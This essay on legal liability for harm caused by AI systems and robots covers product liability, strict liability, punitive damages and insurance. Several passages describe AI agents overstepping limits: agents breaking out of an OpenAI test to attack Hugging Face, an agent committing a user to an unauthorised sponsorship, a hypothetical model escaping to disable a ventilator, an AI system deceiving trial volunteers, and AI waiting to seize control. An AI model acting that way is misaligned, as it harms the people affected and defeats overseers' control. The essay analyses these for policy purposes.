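If the maker sold the robot after 9 December 2026, the family should have a strong case in a country that has adopted the directive. The directive covers both the injury and the glasses, and the maker could not use the robot's changes since the sale as a defence if it could still update the software. Courts must also consider the needs of the people a product is meant for. If a robot made for autistic children cannot cope with unexpected behaviour, it is probably defective regardless of what it learned.

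In another version, a different pupil plays with the robot every day, comes to prefer it to people and becomes depressed. Medically recognised psychological damage counts as injury, but the family would have to show that the robot was at least a likely cause. That is harder here because lonely children may be the ones who seek out a robot in the first place.

### A household robot under a hacker's control

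Suppose a hacker uses a flaw in a household robot's wireless connection to make it shove its owner down the stairs. The hacker is clearly to blame but may be untraceable. Under the directive, the owner can claim full compensation from the maker if the robot's security was worse than the public is entitled to expect.

A successful attack does not prove that the robot was defective, since no product is perfectly secure. The maker might say that the flaw was undiscoverable, but it would have to explain how the hacker found it. If the maker knew of the flaw and sent no update, it has little defence. If it sent one and the owner carelessly failed to install it, the court may reduce or refuse the owner's compensation. An injured guest would be in a better position than the owner, at least if the flaw already existed at the sale, because the guest was not responsible for installing the update.

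The hacker might instead use the robot's camera to spy on the family for a year. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so the family has no claim under the directive and would have to turn to privacy law.

### A model that nobody has sold

Suppose a company in Paris is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes and interferes with a ventilator in someone's home, and the patient dies. Product liability rules cover death, but a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

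The company has not placed the model on the market, because it has not supplied it to anyone. It is less clear whether the company has put the model into service. Putting into service means the first use of an unsold product in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", and the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. The family could plausibly argue that the company was using the model if the model was already writing the company's software, but if the company was only testing whether the model was dangerous, that looks more like development than use. If the company ran the test in California, the first use was not in the EU, wherever the patient lived.

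American law would probably not fill the gap, because strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The family would have to sue for negligence instead, which they could do whether or not anyone sold the model.

Several of these obstacles would apply to Hugging Face. Most of the agents that attacked it ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The other model was on the market, but OpenAI could argue that a version with its safeguards switched off was not the product it sold. In any case, only natural persons can claim under the directive, and Hugging Face is a company.

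This gap is serious because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says some members of the European Parliament think people and businesses are not fully protected against such experiments. One of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

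### Harm that product law does not reach

Even when a product is on the market and defective, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, any data used for work, and money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover. Other kinds of liability may still apply to all these losses, but the claimant then loses the directive's help with proof.

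Damage to public institutions fits these categories badly. If a defective AI agent corrupts a land registry, the state cannot claim, because it is not a natural person and the records are data used for work. A homeowner who cannot sell because she can no longer prove ownership has suffered a purely financial loss, since her house is undamaged. If the agent corrupts an ambulance service's address records and a patient dies waiting, the patient's family may have a claim. The directive gives the ambulance service no claim for the cost of rebuilding its records, and it gives residents no claim for their loss of trust in the service.

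## Strict liability for machines that no care can make safe

A robot can injure someone even if its maker took every reasonable precaution and a court would find no defect in it. Under negligence and product liability, the victim then bears the loss. A broader form of strict liability would make the maker or the user pay simply because the machine caused the harm.

Courts imposed strict liability for dangerous machines long before there were robots. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to an English farmer's haystack, although the crew had been careful. The court made the engine's owner pay for the damage. The judge reasoned that a machine that could not earn enough to cover the damage it did was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

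One argument for strict liability is that it is fair, since the owner profited from the engine and the farmer did not. Strict liability also gives the owner a reason to consider whether the engine is worth running at all. Modern lawyers add that victims often cannot find out what went wrong inside a complicated machine, and strict liability spares them from having to.

### The keeper of a wild animal

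In American law, the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the physical harm it does, however carefully they confined it. An animal counts as wild if its kind is not generally domesticated and is likely to injure people unless restrained. A dog's keeper is traditionally liable without fault only if they knew the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states now have stricter dog-bite statutes.

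An AI agent resembles a tiger in that it acts on its own and its keeper cannot predict every move. The rule for dogs may fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face even better, because OpenAI knew by 7 July 2026 that they did not stay where it put them, much as an owner may know that a dog bites.

The comparison with wild animals fits robots poorly because it places liability on the keeper. When a zoo buys a tiger, the zoo is liable for it instead of the breeder. A family that bought a household robot would likewise be its keeper, even though the maker had trained it and could still change its software. Courts can also sort animals by species because people know roughly how tigers behave, but a harmless robot model may become dangerous after an update.

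Escape is another problem. Under a traditional American rule, the keeper of a native wild animal stops being liable once the animal has escaped and returned to the wild. A court that applied this rule to an AI agent running on strangers' computers would release the maker from liability just when the agent may be most dangerous.

### The employer and the employee's own ventures

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose and supervised them well. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argued in 2020 that this is the best model for AI, better than the rules for products or animals. The AI system would be the agent, and the people or companies it works for would be liable for what it does.

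Much of this applies to robots. A robot, like an employee, uses some discretion in doing work that someone else assigns and profits from. Employers usually have more money than their employees, and a robot has none.

But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it can be hard to say when a machine has. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty with deliberate wrongs, such as an agent hiring a hitman, but finds carelessness harder to judge. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once nearly all of them use the model, it can never do worse than they do. If a household assistant burns the house down, there may be no human job to compare it with. The comparison can also miss the maker's fault, since a model that calls a poisonous mushroom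 edible may have behaved quite reasonably if its maker gave it an unreliable database.

The hardest case for this model is a machine that defies its maker. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", the legal term for an independent venture that serves none of the employer's purposes. A van driver who takes a forbidden short cut to deliver parcels faster is still working for the employer. If the driver abandons the round to rob a bank, the employer is not normally liable for the robbery.

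Overreach is usually like the short cut. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use the agent's records to check whether a chain of subgoals connects the harmful step to the assigned task. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had not authorised that, but it was a means to what he had asked for. The attack on Hugging Face seems similar, because most of the agents were trying to do well on OpenAI's test.

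A revolt looks much more like the bank robbery, so the employer model would excuse the maker in the case that worries people most. Yao answers that the user's liability ends at that point and the developer's strict product liability takes over. That works for an agent on the market, but product liability may not cover an unreleased model.

The frolic rule may make little sense for machines. Employees have private lives and motives that their employers did not give them, but an AI agent's goals come from its training and from the tasks and surroundings people give it, even when nobody intended the result. Some courts already look beyond the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the dry dock holding it, for no reason that served his employer. The court still held the government liable, because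 damage by returning sailors was a risk of running a ship. By the same reasoning, an unwanted goal that emerges from training is a risk of training AI systems.

### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

Blasting with dynamite is the classic abnormally dangerous activity. Many American courts consult the test in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under its third edition, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

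Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI. He also wants punitive damages for near-disasters. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. The argument has four premises.

1. Developing frontier AI creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk.
2. Reasonable care cannot remove that risk.
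3. The risk is one of physical harm.
4. The activity is not in common usage.

The first premise does not require disaster to be likely, since a small chance of an enormous harm can be highly significant. METR's reviewers thought the current risk of catastrophe was low, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give an unlikely but extreme outcome. The danger must also come from the activity itself. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. This weakens the argument for strict liability when criminals misuse a model, but not when the model itself breaks out of a test.

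Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports the second premise partly with developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. This is plausible, and the UN panel reached a similar view. Porcaro's main example, the OpenAI case, is less helpful. He calls it perfect because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards, but that suggests care could have prevented the harm, which makes the case better evidence for a negligence claim.

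Porcaro concedes that the third premise is weak, because courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and damaged property. An agent that steals data may cause neither, but the case for strict liability is much stronger when an agent shuts down a hospital's computers.

On the fourth, Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage", at least for now, because they need enormous computing resources. That is true of training, but a court could consider how many people use the resulting models. The Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common usage even though few companies supply it, because the wires reach almost every building. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers will soon be able to build models with dangerous capabilities.

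Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The second edition of the Restatement supports this prediction because it lists an activity's value to the community among its six factors for strict liability, though the third edition's test omits that factor. Usefulness alone doesn't rule out strict liability, since blasting is useful too and courts still hold blasters strictly liable. But Calo still seems right about what judges will do with a technology that many of them use.

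A legislature could declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, does this for the development, training and release of frontier models. It covers harm that kills 100 people, seriously injures or sickens 500, destroys more than $1 billion of property within a year, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs would not have to prove fault if the harm met any of these criteria, but otherwise they might have to. The developer could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or against its design.

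### How much of an activity people do

Another reason economists favour strict liability is that it affects both how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, while negligence law mostly affects how carefully they do it. Suppose each trip by a delivery robot earns its operator a profit of €0.30 and, even with all reasonable care, causes an average of €0.50 of injury to pedestrians. A careful operator isn't negligent, so it pays nothing for the injuries and makes the trip, although the trip does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the operator would lose an average of €0.20 per trip and leave the robot at the depot.

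Weil applies this to AI. If nobody knows how to prevent a certain kind of dangerous behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. The question is then whether to build the model at all, and Weil thinks courts cannot judge that decision under negligence law. Ramakrishnan replies that they can, citing a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly sells a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone". By the same logic, a developer could be negligent simply for releasing a model it could not make safe.

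Ramakrishnan is right about the law, but Weil points out a practical problem. A jury can judge that a drug does more harm than good because doctors have records of both, but it would find it much harder to say that nobody should have released a general-purpose AI model. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer, who knows more, though a developer that underestimates the risk will still build too much.

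### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do, even though they cannot charge for all the good. Suppose each delivery trip also saves the city €0.40 in traffic and pollution. The trip is now worth making, but strict liability still stops it, because the operator does not receive the €0.40.

Strict liability could also lead a developer to train its model to refuse too many ordinary questions, because the developer would have to pay whenever someone used information about drug doses to harm themselves. Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for the benefits their models provide. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer could collect it and still make the model refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances,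 which would take a great deal of expertise.

Strict liability gives a company little reason to reduce the size of a disaster if even the smaller one would bankrupt it. Under negligence, extra care at least improves the company's chance of owing nothing.

Ramakrishnan defends a modified version of negligence law. One change would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. Lior told Axios something similar about a driverless car that runs a red light. Another change would widen the duty of care, so that a developer could be liable for carelessly releasing an agent that defrauds people. With both changes, many victims would need little more evidence than under strict liability, but a developer could still win by proving it had been careful, which strict liability doesn't allow.

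Even then, Ramakrishnan considers liability inadequate by itself. Fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them, though society depends on developers to do both. The article therefore ends by calling for regulation before harm occurs.

### What victims pay for insurance

Mark Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. He reasons that many victims already have health insurance, so if makers must also insure against the same injuries, they will raise their prices and the public will pay for overlapping cover. Geistfeld is leading an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, so his view may carry some weight with judges.

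Suppose a household robot causes its owners an average of €50 a year in medical costs. Covering these costs through health insurance costs €55, while covering them through the maker's liability insurance costs €75, because lawyers and insurers have to establish that the robot caused each injury. If strict liability adds €75 a year to the price of the robot and health premiums fall by €55, the owners are €20 a year worse off, unless the rule reduces the cost of injuries by at least that much. If health premiums do not fall, the owners pay twice for the same cover.

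The objection is strongest where buyers and victims are the same people and have good insurance. It is weaker for a pedestrian who never bought a robot, since without strict liability the pedestrian's insurance subsidises other people's machines. Health insurance also doesn't replace a dead parent's income. The objection also doesn't show that strict liability is wrong for catastrophes, where a modest reduction in risk could be worth far more than the extra cost of insurance.

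### Machines that are safer than people

Heavier liability for makers could also slow the adoption of machines that would save lives. In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A liability rule that kept such cars off the road could cause more injuries than it compensated.

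Whether strict liability would put safer machines at a disadvantage depends on how much safer they are. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year but have to pay for only 600 of them, because nobody can prove fault in the other 400 cases. Cars that caused 82 per cent fewer injuries would hurt 180 people, and an operator that paid for all of them would owe less than a third of what the human drivers owed. Cars that were only 30 per cent safer would hurt 700, so their operator would pay more than the human drivers did even though its cars were safer. The objection is sound in that case, although a legislature could remove the disadvantage by making human drivers pay without fault as well.

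Waymo's figures don't measure the risk from a frontier model that might attack a power grid. No human does the same job as the model at a known level of risk, so there is no safety record to compare the model's with.

### Who bears the losses that remain

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, propose combining negligence with strict liability. Under manufacturer residual liability, the rule they develop in a companion paper, operators and victims bear the cost of accidents they carelessly cause, and the manufacturer pays for the rest.

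They give the example of a self-driving car that has no information that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. Nobody was careless, and a manufacturer cannot list every slippery road in advance, so a court might find no defect. If the manufacturer has to pay anyway, it has a reason to build cars that collect and share data about such places. The manufacturer will also include the expected cost in the price, so buyers of more dangerous robots will pay more and probably use fewer of them.

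Guerra and colleagues report that in aviation, by contrast, airlines rather than manufacturers have generally paid for accidents involving autopilots, partly because pilots must monitor the autopilot and take over if necessary. This is a poor model for robots that make better decisions than their operators. Overriding such a robot may often be a mistake, so it would be odd to make the operator pay for trusting it.

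This proposal handles a revolt better than the employer model. If a robot defied its user and its maker, and neither the user nor the victim had been careless, the maker would pay regardless of whose purposes the robot was serving.

### Bills in the states

California's ban on blaming the machine removes a defence but does not make AI developers strictly liable. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the Assembly approved a later version, now titled "Independent verification organizations", by 67 votes to 6 in August 2026, and that it has since become law.

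New York's A8833 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system, if the model cost more than $100 million to train. It went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. That bill was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

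The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), introduced on 27 February and referred to the House Judiciary Committee, closely resembles Lior's employer model but has no exception for frolics. A developer would be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if its AI system did something that would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended the conduct or negligently caused it.

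The bill would also take away some of victims' rights by giving developers a complete defence, even against ordinary negligence claims, if their systems had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. If a surgical robot injured a patient while performing as well as a competent surgeon, the patient could recover nothing from the developer, even if the developer had carelessly skipped a test that would have prevented the injury.

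Oddly, the bill could also spare a developer from strict liability because the developer was itself negligent. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' conduct would qualify for strict liability, since a person who broke into those servers would have committed a crime. But OpenAI was the user as well as the developer. If its negligence as a user led to the attack, the strict rule would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to rely on a negligence claim.

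## Harm too large for anyone to pay for

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it does not have enough money to pay the damages a court would award. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it increases what a company owes without increasing what it can pay.

### Why limited assets lead to too little care

Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion runs a project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage (the numbers are invented). The expected damage is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion, but it would save the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

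The Harvard economist Steven Shavell analysed the general case in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Suppose a company with assets y spends x on care, and the probability of an accident causing harm h is then p(x). The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. If the company's assets are smaller than the harm, it can pay at most y, so it minimises x + p(x)y. It stops spending when −p′(x)y = 1, the point where another dollar of care saves it only a dollar in expected payments. The socially best level is higher, where −p′(x)h = 1.

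Suppose the risk in the example is 1% ÷ (1 + x/$100 million), where x is the company's spending on safety. The first $100 million halves the risk, and each further dollar reduces it by less. The company should spend $900 million, which would cut the risk to 0.1%, but it would minimise its own costs by spending nothing. It also has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover damages it would never have to pay.

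Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, applies this analysis to superintelligent AI that evolves in ways its designers did not intend. He argues that the judgment-proof problem could undermine both deterrence and compensation, so he favours safety rules set in advance. His argument combines two problems that can occur separately. A company with only $10 billion will spend too little on preventing a trillion-dollar disaster even if it foresees the disaster perfectly, and no company, however rich, will guard specifically against a danger it has never thought of.

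Leading developers are now much richer than the company in the example. By May 2026, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to raise money at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Owners with that much to lose have almost as much reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster as society does. But victims could collect far less than $900 billion, because most of the valuation reflects hopes for future profits, which the disaster would probably destroy before any court ruled.

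### Three sizes of harm

Some harm is more than the company that caused it can pay for, but not more than insurers can cover. If a robot maker with €20 million in assets causes €1 billion of damage, a large enough insurance policy would compensate every victim.

Other harm is too large for any insurer to cover. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil put the largest available liability policies at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a thousand times as much.

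The most extreme harm would leave no working court or nobody to sue, so liability can be useful only if it changes what a company does beforehand. For this reason, Weil objected in 2024 when Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They would pay after a near miss, a smaller accident suggesting that the same system could have done far worse. In his main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company did not want this to happen, but it could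 not have been confident beforehand that such a system would do nothing worse. Weil would therefore have it pay punitive damages for that larger risk as well as compensation.

Suppose using the system carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $10 trillion loss, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also carries a 1 in 10 risk of a smaller accident that a court could judge. If the company must pay $10 billion in punitive damages when the smaller accident happens, its expected payment is $1 billion, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

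Several people may sue over the same system, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each claimant's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, $1 billion in this case. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions that would have protected this claimant would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If those precautions halve the claimant's risk, EP is 1 when they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 when they reduce it by only a tenth. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

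Suppose a failure with a 1 in 10 chance of happening costs two patients $10 million each. CT is then $2 million, and CP ÷ CT is 5 for each patient. The elasticity is 1 for the first patient, whom the system deceived, and 0.2 for the second, who received a wrong dose because of a clerical bug. The average elasticity is 0.6. The first patient would get about $8.3 billion in punitive damages and the second about $1.7 billion.

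Weil's article defines CT as expected harm but later suggests that a court need only estimate the harm the system actually did. In the example, that would make CT $20 million instead of $2 million, and the punitive damages would total $1 billion. Since the accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the company would expect to pay $100 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion.

### If the warning never comes

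The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil says that punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. The example above is exactly at the limit, with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and awards of $10 billion each, the amount Weil thought insurers would cover. With ten near misses, each award would have to be $1 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

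An AI system that waits until it can succeed in taking control might give no warning. Weil replies that some systems will pursue only their immediate task and will not wait, while others will try to take control and fail. He adds that these near misses need not happen, as long as companies expect them and take care for that reason. But he concedes that if near misses are unlikely, other tools would be needed, possibly including official approval of the kind new drugs require. This is a large concession, because a developer who believes that its system would either behave well or succeed in taking control has no reason to worry about near misses.

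Companies might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The formula is supposed to keep this from reducing their expected payments. If the company in the example halves the chance of a near miss to 1 in 20 and leaves the larger risk alone, the award doubles to $20 billion and its expected payment is still $1 billion. But a company with only $10 billion cannot pay the doubled award. Its expected payment falls to $500 million, so it gains by preventing near misses that would have served as warnings. Weil acknowledges that a company that eliminated small accidents would pay no punitive damages.

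Hiding an accident might be cheaper than preventing it. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia of a breach it had already documented, even though disclosure did not expose it to a $10 billion damages award. Weil's scheme would probably need a duty to report incidents, with penalties large enough to deter companies from hiding them.

### What juries and the Constitution would allow

In the United States, a jury would usually set the award, and experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. If one expert puts the chance of the $10 trillion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award could be anything from $100 million to $100 billion.

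The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed rule to limit this discretion. Punitive damages would rise with each warning sign on a checklist that the accident matched. Weil thinks the checklist is arbitrary and would still leave plenty of room for judgment, since a system may be only partly self-improving, for example. He would have juries hear rival experts and estimate the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it when training or deploying the system. He points out that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little if they are too high as often as too low.

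That last reply doesn't account for the limit on what a company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award $19 billion and half would award $1 billion. The average award would be correct, but a company with $10 billion would pay an average of only $5.5 billion. It couldn't pay the part of an award that exceeds its assets, so awards that are too high wouldn't fully offset awards that are too low.

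Weil's comparison of liability with regulation is stronger. A regulator writing detailed safety rules has to know both how large the risk is and how to reduce it, but a jury only has to know how large it is. Weil thinks developers are better placed than Congress to work out how to reduce it.

A larger obstacle is that American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for abolishing that requirement, but he told AXRP that courts probably would not do so. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil does not expect to be more persuasive.

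Weil also writes that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never happened, which seems slightly too pessimistic. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The Court has since been stricter, saying in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The two patients lost $20 million between them, so nine times their compensation would be $180 million, less than 2 per cent of what Weil's formula requires.

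In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly everyone at risk in a catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil replies that a state could pass a statute, which would at least give companies fair notice of what they might owe. Notice is one of the Court's concerns, but a statute would not obviously remove its objection to punishing a defendant for the risk to people outside the case.

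Most US states let relatives sue for what they have lost through a death, but damages do not include the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule means that a quick and painless extinction would cause no compensable loss, because it would leave no bereaved relatives, medical bills or suffering. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislatures to fix it.

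### Insurance on the nuclear model

Punitive damages do little to restrain a company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary, because they expect never to pay. Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before training or deploying advanced systems, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. Because the insurer would have its own money at stake, the developer would have to convince it that the system was safe. If a company could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would cover harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would be needed only for the risk above it. Weil was still advocating both measures in 2026, according to the notice of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

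Nuclear power is the main precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for a nuclear accident and, in exchange, guarantees that a large sum will be available to victims. After a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The operator's insurer | $500 million |
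| Shared pool, collected after an accident | The operators of all large reactors | Up to about $166 million per reactor, nearly $16 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress has promised to consider what to do | No fixed sum |

The pool also gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their reactors, because each may have to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant. But the money would arrive slowly, because an operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year.

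Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for copying this system. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and solely liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Making only the developer liable would save money on lawsuits and let insurers commit more cover to the developer, because they would not also be insuring everyone who uses the model. The law would cap the developer's liability and make insurance compulsory.

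Weil criticises the cap on nuclear liability as favouring the industry. He says it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, whereas for AI the main purpose should be to prevent catastrophe. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a legal cap well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay for more of the risk than it does now. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

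Trout's point holds in the earlier example. A company with $10 billion and a 1 per cent risk of disaster expects to pay $100 million if it has no insurance. If it had to insure itself for $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion. If the insurer could tell how safe the project was and set the premium accordingly, the company would gain by spending about $350 million on care, whereas without insurance it would spend nothing. That is still well below the $900 million that would be best for society.

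Much therefore depends on what insurers can find out. Trout expects them to behave almost like regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry, where they send specialised engineers to inspect plants. The industry also set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Trout thinks private inspectors could be more effective than public agencies are now, but he does not suggest they could replace regulation.

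Nuclear insurance is an imperfect precedent for AI. The US scheme has never faced an accident that came close to using up its money. Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at a US commercial plant, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer of insurance covered. The pool also depends on having about 95 reactors whose owners can share the bill. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a disaster caused by one might wipe out much of the value of the others just as their contributions came due. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so inspectors have something to check, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI safe.

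### Insurers back away from AI

Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it, and many have been moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American industry, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

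Insurers seem to fear many simultaneous losses more than a single large one. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. An insurer can normally rely on most of its customers not having large losses in the same year, but not if they all depend on the same model. A software fault shared by a fleet of household robots poses the same problem.

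Some specialised insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. The amounts are tiny compared with the cost of a catastrophe. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. That year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

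If the law required $200 billion of insurance and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier AI. Weil might accept that outcome. He told AXRP that if nobody will insure laboratories that make viruses more dangerous at a price they can afford, perhaps they should not do the research. A legislature that wanted the technology would have to lower the requirement or supply the insurance itself.

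### The state as last insurer

Governments have often stepped in when private insurers would not cover a risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged very high prices for it. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a programme in which the Treasury shares the largest losses. The Treasury now pays 80 per cent of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, with a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

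A state may also become the insurer without planning to. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without fault and without limit, but required only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation for the 2011 meltdowns came to more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times as much. The owner could not pay this, so the government took control of the company and provided the money through a special fund, which the industry is supposed to repay over decades. The state had collected no premium for taking on this risk.

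In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes requiring developers to buy insurance from the government, at a price based on how dangerous their systems appear to be. Experts, including the developers' own staff, would estimate the danger. To encourage honesty, the scheme would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

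For the system with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $10 trillion loss, a fair fee would be $1 billion. The developer would owe it even if no smaller accident ever gave warning of the danger. The fee could also deter a developer from risking human extinction, because it is due beforehand, when someone can still collect it. As compensation, the scheme is limited, like any other insurance, by the insurer's ability to pay. A government could borrow or raise taxes to cover far larger losses than a private insurer could, but it could not pay if the state collapsed.

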